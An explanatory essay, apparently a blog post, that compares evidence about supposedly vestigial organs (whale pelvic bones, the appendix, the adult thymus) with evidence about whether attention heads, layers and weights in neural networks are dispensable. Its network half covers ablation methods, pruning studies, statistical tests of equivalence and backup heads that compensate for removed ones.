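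Dines, Otárola-Castillo and colleagues (2014), in *Sexual Selection Targets Cetacean Pelvic Bones*, compared species of whales and dolphins to test whether their pelvic bones matter for mating. The muscles that control the penis attach to these bones. If the bones do matter, they should be larger in species whose males compete more intensely to father young. Such males tend to produce more sperm, so the researchers measured competition by the size of the testes relative to the body. Species with relatively large testes also had relatively large pelvic bones. The researchers found no such pattern for a pair of ribs, which makes it less likely that these species have larger bones in general.

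This is good evidence that selection still acts on the pelvic bones. One of the researchers presented the result as a challenge to calling them vestigial. Freethought Blogs' *Vestigial learn what it means* (2014) did not dispute the study but objected to that interpretation, and quoted Darwin's sentence about organs with two purposes. The objection is correct. In land mammals, the pelvis carries the weight of the hind legs and anchors genital muscles. Whale pelvic bones still anchor those muscles but no longer support legs, so they are vestigial in that one role.

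The study does refute the claim that the bones are useless leftovers that selection has not yet removed. Anyone who concluded that they were useless because they are small and no longer connected to the spine would have been wrong.

### The appendix

Darwin thought that the caecum, the pouch where the large intestine begins, shrank in the ancestors of humans when their diet changed, and that the appendix is what remains of the shortened part. His evidence, in a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Rudiments and vestiges*, is that the appendix is small, varies greatly between people and is sometimes partly closed. He adds: "Not only is it useless, but it is sometimes the cause of death".

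Wiedersheim took figures on the closure from the pathologist Hugo Ribbert. The channel inside the appendix was open in every newborn, but partly or fully closed in 4% of children under ten, 25% of people in their thirties and more than half of those over 60. Wiedersheim took this as a sign that the organ was degenerating. But the figures describe changes within a lifetime, and an organ can decline with age because it does most of its work early in life. Wiedersheim himself described such an organ, the thymus, which starts to shrink after the second year of life.

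By the twentieth century, the appendix's apparent uselessness had become a joke. Alfred Romer and Thomas Parsons wrote in a textbook, quoted by TalkOrigins, that "its major importance would appear to be financial support of the surgical profession."

The appendix now has two main proposed uses. Its wall contains a lot of immune tissue, which may help the body learn to tolerate harmless gut bacteria and attack dangerous ones, especially in childhood. Bollinger, Barbas and colleagues (2007), in *Biofilms in the large bowel suggest an apparent function of the human vermiform appendix*, proposed that it also shelters useful bacteria. The appendix is a narrow dead end away from the main flow of the gut, so its bacteria could repopulate the large intestine after severe diarrhoea empties it.

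The strongest evidence that the appendix is useful comes from other mammals. Smith, Parker and colleagues (2017) compared 533 species in *Morphological evolution of the mammalian cecum and cecal appendix*. They estimated that an appendix had evolved separately between 29 and 41 times and disappeared at most 12 times. Rabbits, wombats and all the great apes have one. A useless structure could evolve repeatedly as a by-product of something else, such as the way the caecum grows, but it is harder to explain why lineages that gained one so seldom lost it. The count depends on which pouches the researchers call an appendix, since no sharp line separates an appendix from a tapering caecum.

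Whether the appendix is vestigial depends more on this history than on any discovery about its use. TalkOrigins also quotes Joseph McCabe, who wrote in 1912 that the appendix would still be the shrunken remainder of a larger intestine "even if it were found to have a certain use". He is right if the appendix did shrink from a larger intestine. But if it evolved as a structure in its own right, and the ancestors of the apes already had one much like ours, then it is wrong to call it vestigial, even if it does nothing. The comparison between species makes Darwin's account doubtful, although it doesn't rule out some shrinkage in our own lineage.

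### Life without an appendix

If the appendix shelters useful bacteria, people without one should recover less well from gut infections. Researchers have studied this in infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, often after antibiotics have killed its competitors. *The appendix may protect against Clostridium difficile recurrence* (Im, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) found that the infection came back less often in hospital patients who still had an appendix. *Appendectomy is not associated with adverse outcomes in Clostridium difficile infection* (Khanna, Baddour and colleagues, 2013) looked for the same effect among the residents of one American county and didn't find it. The idea may still be right, but tests of this prediction have given it little support so far.

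Other studies have found differences in health many years after the operation. *Childhood appendectomy, tonsillectomy, and risk for premature acute myocardial infarction* (Janszky, Mukamal and colleagues, 2011) followed Swedes born between 1955 and 1970. Those who had their appendix removed before age 20 were about a third more likely to have an early heart attack. Their risk was still very low, because early heart attacks are rare.

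Losing the appendix has instead been linked to a lower risk of ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the large intestine. *Appendectomy and Protection against Ulcerative Colitis* (Andersson, Olaison and colleagues, 2001) compared 212,963 Swedes who had lost their appendix with the same number who had not. Colitis was less common among those who had lost it because of appendicitis, but not among those who had it removed for unexplained stomach pain. Since both groups lost the same organ, the removal itself doesn't easily explain the difference. This suggests that people who get appendicitis differ from others in some way that also protects them from colitis.

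An experiment can separate these possibilities. In the ACCURE trial, which reported in 2025, researchers randomly chose which of about 200 people with controlled colitis would have their appendix removed. Within a year, the disease had returned in 36% of those who had the operation and 56% of the others. In these patients, at least, the appendix does something harmful. The trial shows that it has a causal role in the disease, but not what, if anything, selection has kept it for.

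The follow-up studies show that most people live normally without an appendix, but they provide much less evidence about whether it was useful to our ancestors. The patients had clean water, enough food and doctors who could treat an infection, whereas a reserve of gut bacteria would matter most to a child who had repeated diarrhoea and none of these advantages.

Even very large studies would miss a difference that selection could act on. Suppose 2% of people with an appendix die before age 40, and losing it raises this to 2.1%. By the formula used earlier for mice, a study would need about 315,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, 1.5 times as many as in the Swedish colitis study. Yet one extra death per 1,000 people before or during the years when they have children is up to ten times the smallest disadvantage that selection can act on in humans.

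The appendix can also do harm, since appendicitis often killed people before surgeons could treat it. An organ can have a useful function and still do more harm than good in a given environment. A study of overall survival would measure only the net effect of the benefit and the harm.

### The adult thymus

The thymus lies behind the breastbone. It is large in childhood and shrinks from an early age, until fat has replaced most of it. Wiedersheim could not say what it was for. The editor of the English translation added the zoologist John Beard's suggestion that it protects the gills in fishes, much as the tonsils protect the throat. Beard was close, because the thymus is part of the immune system. T cells, white blood cells that recognise infected and cancerous cells, mature there.

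The immunologist Jacques Miller discovered the function of the thymus in 1961 by removing it from newborn mice, which then had few T cells and died of infections. Adult mice seemed healthy after the same operation because they had already built up a stock of T cells, many of which live for a long time and can divide. In 1962, Miller showed that the adult thymus still had a function by exposing mice to radiation, which destroys immune cells. Mice with a thymus gradually recovered their immune responses, while those without one recovered poorly. Keeping the adult mice in clean cages for a few weeks, without this test, would have suggested that they no longer needed the organ.

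People who lost the thymus as adults also had no obvious trouble. Surgeons often remove it to treat a tumour or an autoimmune disease, or to reach the heart.

Kooshesh, Foy and colleagues (2023) examined what happened to such patients later in *Health Consequences of Thymus Removal in Adults*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used hospital records from Boston to compare 1,146 adults who had lost their thymus with 1,146 similar adults who had had heart or chest surgery and kept it. They also compared a larger group of patients, followed for more than five years, with the general American population:

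| Outcome | Thymus removed | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Died within five years (matched surgical patients) | 8.1% | 2.8% |
| Developed cancer within five years (matched surgical patients) | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Died from any cause (general population) | 9.0% | 5.2% |
| Died from cancer (general population) | 2.3% | 1.5% |

Autoimmune disease was about equally common in the two surgical groups. But among patients with no history of infection, cancer or autoimmune disease before the operation, 12.3% of those whose thymus was removed developed autoimmune disease, compared with 7.9% of those who kept it.

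These differences are large for an organ that many doctors considered dispensable in adults. The obvious objection is that surgeons don't remove the thymus at random. They may remove it because a scan showed a suspicious lump, and patients with such lumps are more likely to have cancer already. Matching people by age and sex doesn't correct for this, and excluding those with a known illness still leaves people whose illness hadn't been diagnosed.

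The comparison group may also have been unusually healthy. Only 2.8% of the surgical patients who kept their thymus died within five years, while 5.2% of the general population did. These figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from separate analyses with different patients and lengths of follow-up, but I wouldn't expect people who have just had chest surgery to do better than the public. Patients without a thymus were 2.9 times as likely to die as the comparison group but 1.7 times as likely as the general population, and I trust the smaller figure more.

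Blood tests make it more plausible that losing the thymus caused some of the harm. The researchers tested 22 patients without a thymus and 19 with one, on average 14 years after surgery. T cells that have recently left the thymus carry small loops of DNA, which become rarer as the cells divide. The patients without a thymus had about a third as many of these loops and more signalling molecules that promote inflammation. The adult thymus therefore still makes new T cells, as it does in mice. The tests can't show how many of the deaths resulted from making fewer new T cells.

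A randomised trial avoids the problem of who gets the operation, and one has been done for myasthenia gravis, an autoimmune disease that weakens the muscles. In *Randomized Trial of Thymectomy in Myasthenia Gravis* (2016), Wolfe, Kaminski and colleagues assigned 126 patients to drug treatment with or without removal of the thymus. Over three years, those who had the operation were stronger and needed less medication. This doesn't contradict the Boston study, since an organ that contributes to one person's disease may protect another person. The trial was also far too small to show whether removing the thymus affects survival. At the death rates in the Boston study, about five of 63 patients without a thymus would die within five years, compared with about two of 63 with one, and that difference could easily arise by chance.

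## Removing heads, layers and weights from networks

A researcher can switch off an attention head in a copy of a network and give both versions the same texts. This comparison is far better controlled than any in medicine, where surgeons can't put a thymus back to compare the same patient with and without one. But the result still depends on what the researcher replaces the head's output with, how many other parts they remove with it, whether they train the model further afterwards, and how they test it.

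### Two studies from 2019

In May 2019, two groups reported that translation models could lose many of their heads. Both studied transformers with an encoder, which processes the original sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. Some heads attend within the encoder, some within the decoder, and some from the decoder to the encoder. Both groups measured quality by BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely the word sequences in a machine translation match those in a human one.

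In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from trained models without retraining them. Their English-to-French model had 288 heads, 96 of them in the encoder. They also tested BERT, which has 144 heads, on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Zeroing one head at a time changed the translation model's score of 36.05 by a statistically significant amount for only eight of the 96 encoder heads, and removing four of those eight improved it. The largest loss was 0.53 points. Most layers still worked with only their best head after the other 15 were removed, but doing this to the last layer of attention from the decoder to the encoder lowered the score by 13.56 points.

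To remove heads from the whole model, they needed to rank them. They multiplied each head's output by a number ξ, which is 1 normally and 0 when the head is gone, and scored the head by how strongly the loss L responds to that number:

importance of a head = average of |∂L/∂ξ| over many texts

They removed the lowest-scoring heads first, a tenth of the total at a time. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% with no noticeable harm, but further cuts made performance drop sharply. When they pruned only the encoder's own heads and kept a fifth of them, the score fell to around 30. Yet 88 of those 96 heads had made no significant difference when removed alone, much as a person can lose either kidney but not both.

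Elena Voita, who later led the search for silent neurons in OPT, took a different approach. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, kept training the model while they removed heads. They gave each head a gate that could open or close, and trained the model to minimise:

translation loss + λ × expected number of open gates

"Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention: Specialized Heads Do the Heavy Lifting ..." (Voita et al., 2019) gives each attention head a gate and adds a penalty for open gates, weighted by λ, during training. A larger λ closes more gates. The decoder was frozen so that it couldn't take over the encoder's work. In an English-to-Russian model, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, by only 0.15. In a model trained on film and television subtitles, removing 44 of 48 lowered it by 0.25.

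The researchers had already identified what some of the heads did. Some attended to the neighbouring word, some linked verbs to their subjects or objects, and one attended to the rarest words in the sentence. These specialised heads were removed last. But as the number of heads fell, some that had tracked word positions began to track grammar as well. The experiment therefore shows that an encoder can learn to work with ten heads, but it doesn't show that the other 38 had been doing nothing.

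The removed heads may also have helped during training. Voita and colleagues pruned all three kinds of attention, cutting the model from 144 heads to 26, and its score fell from 29.6 to 28.9. A model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads scored 28.4. The pruned model's extra training could explain part of this gap.

Some heads may still be surplus in a stronger sense. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the data contain F hidden features and the network has H heads. About H − F heads can be removed without much loss, leaving roughly one for each feature. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has to represent, so we can't use this result to work out how many of its heads are surplus.

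### What to put in the head's place

Michel and colleagues removed a head by replacing its output with zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, so it may not be neutral. A head might add nearly the same large vector to every text, and the later layers may have developed to work with that vector present.

It helps to divide a head's output on a text x into its average over many texts, μ, and the part that varies, δ(x). *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this division to compare zero ablation with mean ablation, which replaces the output with μ. A third method, resample ablation, uses the head's output from a different text, x′. If m is the length of μ and σ² is the average squared length of δ(x), the three methods change the head's output by different amounts:

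| Method | New output | What the model loses | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The average and the variation | m² + σ² |
| Mean ablation | μ | The variation | σ² |
| Resample ablation | μ + δ(x′) | The correct variation, with another text's in its place | 2σ² |

Suppose that a head's output has a mean m of 10 and a standard deviation σ of 1. Zero ablation produces an average squared change of 101, mean ablation 1 and resample ablation 2. Zeroing this head could ruin the model, while the other methods would hardly affect it. The head's output carries almost no information about the particular text, but the model still depends on its constant part. If m is 0 and σ is 5, zero and mean ablation are identical, and resample ablation produces twice the average squared change.

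Zero ablation shows whether a developer could delete the head. Mean ablation shows whether the model uses the information the head picks up from each text. Resample ablation also tests this, but it gives the model false information, which can do more harm than no information. For example, if a head normally passes on the name "John", resampling might replace it with "Susan" from another sentence.

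Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second kind of harm spoofing, as distinct from the harm of deleting information. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant output that does the least damage on a given task, a method they call optimal ablation. No other replacement that doesn't depend on the current text can do less damage on average, because the average damage from randomly chosen constants can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

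They tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and Mary gives something to someone. The model should name John as the recipient. For the median component (an attention head or a layer of neurons), optimal ablation caused only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. So most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from the replacement rather than the missing information.

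The choice of method also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with one from a more careful test, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation. But optimal ablation fits its constant to one task, so a component that looks unimportant on that task may still matter on others.

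The differences can be large when researchers ablate many parts at once. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced a random half of the numbers in the head outputs of Mistral 7B. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 50% with mean ablation, to 48% with zero ablation, and to between 18% and 27% with outputs from random or generated text. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results because most of the numbers in the head outputs vary around zero. In a model that classifies images, zero and mean ablation both gave 48.7% accuracy, and resampling lowered it only to 39.3%.

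Different replacement methods sometimes agree on which parts matter. *Beyond Importance* (2026) finds that the first layer of neurons in GPT-2 small matters most for recalling facts under both zero and mean ablation, although the size of the effect differs. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that three replacements agreed to within seven points when researchers removed a set of important components. But when they kept only those components and replaced everything else, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zero ablation and 3% with resampling. A claim that some components are sufficient, and so that the rest are unnecessary, can therefore depend heavily on the replacement.

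*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets a stricter standard for pieces of a network's weight matrices. A set of pieces is completely unimportant on a given input only if a researcher can remove all of them, any selection of them, or part of each without changing the output. A pair of heads that can replace each other would fail this test, because removing both would change the output.

### States the network never meets

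An ablated model may process combinations of numbers that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose two numbers inside a network always form a point no more than 1 from (0, 0), and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur naturally. If a researcher combines the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from (0, 0) and so would never occur naturally.

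They prove that something similar can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes, and found unnatural states in real models under three common kinds of intervention. This may not matter, since the difference may not affect later layers, but it is dangerous if an unnatural state activates a pathway that stays dormant on ordinary texts.

This risk usually makes a useless part look useful, because the strange replacement may itself cause the model to break down. It can also make a useful part look useless, because a dormant pathway may happen to produce the right answer. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore more convincing if several different replacements also change nothing. Even then, other heads may have compensated for the loss, as the next section discusses.

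### Small weights and hard tasks

Pruning can also remove individual weights, and the simplest method deletes those closest to zero. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2023) argues that these small weights look dispensable only because researchers test pruned networks on easy tasks. The name comes from the idea that DNA once dismissed as junk turned out to be useful. The paper confuses junk DNA with noncoding DNA, but its claim about networks doesn't depend on the analogy.

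Yin and colleagues pruned several models and varied the difficulty of their tasks in six ways, such as changing the number of training examples, the length of the passage that contained an answer, and the number of options in a multiple-choice question. In general, the harder the task, the fewer weights they could remove before performance fell. Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, could lose up to 14% of its weights without scoring lower on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, if the prompt included five solved examples. Without examples, the same cut lowered its score.

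Part of this pattern may come from measuring damage as the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, which makes questions with more options look more fragile. Suppose that pruning reduces a model to guessing. With two options, accuracy might fall from 70% to 50%, a relative drop of 29%. With four options, it might fall from 50% to 25%, a relative drop of 50%, even though in both cases the model loses all its ability to do better than chance. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between prompts with and without examples in the same way, because the chance of guessing correctly stays the same.

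The retraining experiment is more informative. Using a smaller model called RoBERTa, the researchers compared four ways of training it for a new task:

- They trained all the weights.
- They kept the small weights but froze them at their original values.
- They deleted the small weights permanently.
- They deleted the small weights but let them grow back during training.

The models that kept the original small weights did better than those that lost them, even when the lost weights could grow back. Freezing the smallest 90% of the weights did not hurt performance on easier tasks, and on harder tasks the same was true of the smallest 70%. The small weights therefore mattered because of the values they had acquired in the original training, not because the model needed spare weights to adjust.

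Yin and colleagues call the damage irreversible, but their evidence doesn't show this. They retrained the models on data for particular tasks, a tiny amount compared with the text used in the original training. Much longer training might have restored what was missing.

### Cutting out whole layers

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) found that some models could lose nearly half their layers and still do well on MMLU.

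They looked for blocks of layers that change the residual stream very little. If x is the vector that enters a block and y is the vector that leaves it, their measure of change is:

d = (1/π) × arccos[x·y ÷ (|x||y|)]

The measure, d, is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The researchers removed the block with the smallest average d, joined the remaining layers and retrained the model briefly to repair the join. The blocks they removed were mostly in the later part of the network. Llama-2-70B kept almost its full MMLU score until they had removed between 40% and 50% of its layers, then fell to about 25%, the score for guessing. The scores of Qwen models fell in the same way after the removal of only about 20% of their layers.

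Gromov and colleagues asked whether the deeper layers were useless, and their tests suggest they were not. Scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense) began to fall as soon as the researchers removed any layers. The loss on ordinary web text also rose steadily, even where the MMLU score stayed flat. MMLU held up even when the model had to write out its reasoning first. The researchers took this as some evidence that deeper layers help with reasoning, not just with producing long answers.

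Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, later tested the same kind of cut on much longer chains of reasoning by removing layers from Qwen3-8B. The model's MMLU score declined gradually. But on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that can require thousands of tokens of working, its accuracy collapsed after one layer was removed and was close to zero once 10% of the layers were gone.

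Losing a single layer did not always do so much damage. In a separate test that limited the length of the model's reasoning, Qwen3-8B with one layer missing still improved when it was allowed more tokens, but with two or three missing it gained little from them. Training on 10,000 worked solutions helped these versions but left them far below the original.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tried harder to repair the models. They removed a quarter of the layers and retrained the models on answers written by the original models. Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that required it to write an answer. They then retrained every weight on mathematics problems from the same collection as the GSM8K test. Llama's score on that test rose from 0.9% to 51.5%,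 compared with 79.3% for the original. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%.

To find out what had gone wrong, Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time. Without certain middle layers, Llama often failed at sums as simple as (7 + 5) − 6. It had to produce only the first token of the answer, so the errors can't be explained by the difficulty of writing a long solution. Without layer 23, Qwen often left brackets unmatched in computer code. Removing layers did much less damage overall to summaries of news articles, so an experimenter who tested only summaries could have mistaken many important layers for useless ones.

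A test can also miss damage on the task it measures. After layer 24 was removed from Mistral 7B, the model kept rambling once it had given a valid answer, but its scores showed no matching drop because the scoring ignored everything after that answer.

### Lost abilities and lost answers

A lower score doesn't always mean the model has lost an ability. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, found that pruned reasoning models often reach the right answer and then fail to finish. On problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had solved before pruning, increasing the share of deleted weights from 50% to 60% raised the proportion of attempts that never finished from 3.8% to 16.8%. The proportion that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

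With 60% of the weights deleted, about 41% of the unfinished attempts already contained the correct answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. The model then looped until it ran out of tokens. Allowing four times as many tokens hardly helped. Adding a vector to the residual stream that pushed the model towards finishing improved its accuracy without restoring any deleted weights. Those weights had still done something, since the original model rarely got stuck, but anyone who looked only at the score would have been wrong about what they did.

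Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, found a similar problem with factual questions. They deleted half the weights of Qwen3-8B and tested the pruned model on questions that the original could answer both by writing the answer and by choosing it from a list. For 39% of the Swahili questions and 12% of the English ones, the pruned model could still choose the right answer but no longer wrote it.

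In such cases across all the languages, the model typically ranked the first token of the correct answer third or fourth, so it had come close to producing that answer. In Swahili, adding one solved example to the prompt reduced the gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5. Some of the recorded errors may also reflect strict marking. In one example, the original model gave the date of the Azores' discovery as around 1427, and the pruned model gave it as the 15th century. Wen and colleagues count the second answer as wrong, though it is true and only less precise.

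These results don't contradict the evidence that removing layers damages arithmetic, because Nguyen and colleagues removed individual weights instead. When they removed 70% of the weights, the model also became much worse at recognising where to stop. Removing layers and removing weights do different kinds of damage, which a single accuracy score can't distinguish.

### What a one-point margin can hide

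Researchers often call a part dispensable if accuracy stays within one percentage point of the original after they remove it. On a benchmark with 14,000 questions, about the size of MMLU, one point is 140 answers. Losing them might not matter much if they were scattered at random, but they could all be answers to the same kind of question.

MMLU covers 57 subjects, with an average of about 246 questions each. Suppose that removing a head lowers a model's score in one average-sized subject from 80% to the 25% it would get by guessing. The model gets about 135 fewer questions right, and its overall score falls by just under one point. Someone who checked only the overall score would judge the head dispensable, even though removing it erased the model's knowledge of that subject.

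Losses can be this uneven. When Wen and colleagues deleted half the weights of Qwen3-8B, its accuracy in writing answers fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili. If 95% of the questions had been in English and 5% in Swahili, the overall loss would have been only about 2.1 points.

The overall score also hides changes that cancel out. If a model loses 700 correct answers and gains 560 others, its score falls by one point, just as it would if the model had lost 140 and gained none. Researchers should report how many answers changed in each direction, and break the results down by subject, language and type of task.

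### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Michel and colleagues used significance tests to decide whether a head mattered. Such a test estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if removing the head had no real effect. As with the healthy mice, a non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small to detect the effect.

Their results for BERT illustrate the problem. When they kept only the best head in layer 9, accuracy fell by 0.96 points, which was not significant at their threshold of p < 0.01. The test set has about 9,800 questions, and models like this usually get about 84% of them right. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the margin of error is wide enough that the true loss could easily be 1.8 points. The strict threshold makes the problem worse because it reduces false positives by making real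 effects easier to miss, and missing a real effect is the more tempting mistake here.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first states the largest loss that would be acceptable, then asks whether the data rule out anything larger. When only losses matter, and not gains, statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Suppose that a model loses b correct answers and gains c on a test of n questions. The loss in accuracy and its standard error are:

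loss = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] ÷ n

If the loss plus 1.645 standard errors is below the stated bound, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that the true loss is below it too. Two imaginary experiments show how much this differs from an ordinary significance test:

| | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 14,000 |
| Correct answers lost | 12 | 420 |
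| Correct answers gained | 6 | 350 |
| Measured loss | 3 points | 0.5 points |
| Significant at the 5% level? | No | Yes |
| Largest plausible loss | 6.5 points | 0.8 points |

The small test can't rule out a serious loss, even though the difference it measured isn't significant. In the large test the difference is significant, but the loss is probably less than one point. A researcher who looked only at significance would remove the first part and keep the second, although there is much stronger evidence that the second is nearly dispensable.

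Ruling out a very small loss in accuracy takes many test questions. Suppose that removing a part turns 2.5% of answers from right to wrong and another 2.5% from wrong to right, so that average accuracy stays the same. To have an 80% chance of showing that any loss is below one percentage point, a researcher needs about 3,100 questions. Showing that it is below a tenth of a point takes about 310,000, far more than MMLU contains.

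The bound also applies only to the kind of question tested and to the parts removed in that experiment. If separate tests show that removing any one of 100 heads lowers the score by less than half a point, removing all of them could still lower it by nearly 50 points if the effects add up, and by more if the heads compensate for one another's removal.

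## When other parts cover for the missing one

Suppose that a model solves 80 problems out of 100, and that two of its attention heads, A and B, can each supply a fact that most of the problems require. If a researcher removes either head, the other still supplies the fact and the score stays at 80. Removing both leaves the model without the fact, and it solves only 20. A researcher who tested each head separately could report that neither contributes anything, and then delete both.

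### What single removals miss

The first row of this table describes the redundant pair. The other rows describe pairs that work differently but cause the same loss when both heads are gone:

| How the heads work | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Shapley value of each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Each adds its own share | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
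| The model needs both | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 |

If either head is enough on its own, the losses from removing each one separately add up to less than the loss from removing both. If the model needs both heads, for example because A passes information to B, the separate losses add up to more.

The last column comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. Imagine restoring heads one at a time to a model that has lost all of them. A head's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when that head returns, over every possible order:

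Shapley value of A = average over all orders of [v(S with A) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of heads restored before A, and v is the score with only those heads working. In a redundant pair, the first head restored adds 60 to the score and the second adds nothing, so each adds 30 on average. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies this calculation to the attention heads of transformers.

The Shapley value distinguishes a redundant head from a dead neuron, which single removal can't do. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) proves that a neuron with zero output has a Shapley value of zero, since adding it changes nothing in any combination. But the value is 30 in every row of the table, so a researcher can't use it to tell whether two heads are redundant. It also shrinks as the number of backups grows. With ten interchangeable heads, each would have a value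 of only 6, and a researcher who deleted every low-value head might delete all ten.

The larger problem is the number of tests. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads takes 144 runs through the test set, and testing every pair takes 10,296. An exact Shapley value requires testing every combination, about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers can instead average over a random sample of orders, which takes about 144 runs per order. For head A in the redundant pair, 100 orders would take about 14,400 runs and give a standard error of 3 answers. *Neuron Shapley* (2020), which applies the method to single neurons, lists the amount of computation as a drawback.

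When heads are restored in random order, on average half of the others are still missing when a given head returns. The translation model that Michel and colleagues pruned got much worse after losing more than about a fifth of its heads. A head's Shapley value may therefore depend largely on how the head behaves in a model that barely works.

### Genes that respond to a broken relative

Duplicate genes are biology's closest equivalent to the redundant pair. Zebrafish, whose ancestors duplicated their whole genome, have two related muscle genes, *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*. Losing *smyd1b* causes muscle disease, but extra activity from *smyd1a* can prevent it, according to *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart*. The fish's cells don't provide this extra activity when *smyd1b* is missing, so a researcher has to increase it.

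Sometimes the cell does make a related gene more active, which biologists call genetic compensation. The best-known case comes from a 2015 study by Rossi and colleagues, summarised in *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure*. Disabling *egfl7*, a gene active in the lining of blood vessels, caused no obvious defects in zebrafish. But embryos had severely malformed blood vessels when the researchers left the gene intact and reduced its product, using a short synthetic molecule to block its RNA.

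Biologists had often blamed such differences on side effects of the blocking molecule, as El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017) note in *Genetic compensation*. But Rossi and colleagues found that the fish with the disabled gene, unlike those with blocked RNA, had increased transcription of the Emilin genes, whose products are also part of the material around cells. This doesn't rule out side effects, but it explains why the mutants were healthy.

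The trigger appears to be faulty RNA. Many disabling mutations put a stop signal too early in a gene, and cells destroy the faulty RNA copied from it. El-Brolosy and colleagues (2019) linked this destruction to increased activity in related genes. According to *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events*, removing a protein needed to destroy the RNA at least partly prevents the response, and mutations that leave the gene producing no RNA don't cause it. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* describes RNA fragments that activate related genes when researchers put them into cells. The match between the fragment's sequence and the target gene's is critical.

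The method of removal can therefore determine whether a gene looks dispensable. A mutation that introduces an early stop signal may activate other genes that compensate for the lost one, while deleting the entire gene avoids this response. *Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that worms with an early stop in the gene *act-5* look normal as long as the response works. A related gene, normally active mainly in other tissues, switches on in the intestine, where the worm usually relies on *act-5*. The response isn't universal, though. *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* found no evidence of it in wild yeast with naturally shortened genes.

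### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across backups while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the earlier ones about Mary and John. When John is the giver, the answer should be "Mary". They found three heads, which they called name movers, that attend to the right name and copy it into the prediction. They measured success by the difference between the model's scores for the two names, which averaged 3.56 in favour of the right one.

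Removing all three name movers lowered this margin by only 5%. The researchers then found eight other heads that made up for the loss, which they called backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names about equally, and two had mostly copied the wrong name.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backups compensated in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In their version of the experiment, removing the name movers reduced the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their usual outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' extra output had made up for some of the loss. Removing all the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

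They also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in an intact model. Both can have the same output, the same gradient and no effect when removed. To tell them apart, Gong and colleagues first remove the heads whose backups they want to find, then measure:

growth = effect of removing a head after the name movers are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

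This takes two runs for each candidate head, plus two that all the candidates share, or 284 runs for GPT-2's other 141 heads. The growth score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers began by removing three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, worse than guessing.

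The method therefore works only if researchers already know which heads to remove first. It was also much less accurate for other groups of heads. The growth score agreed with a separate measure of compensation in 11 of 12 tests on these groups, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12.

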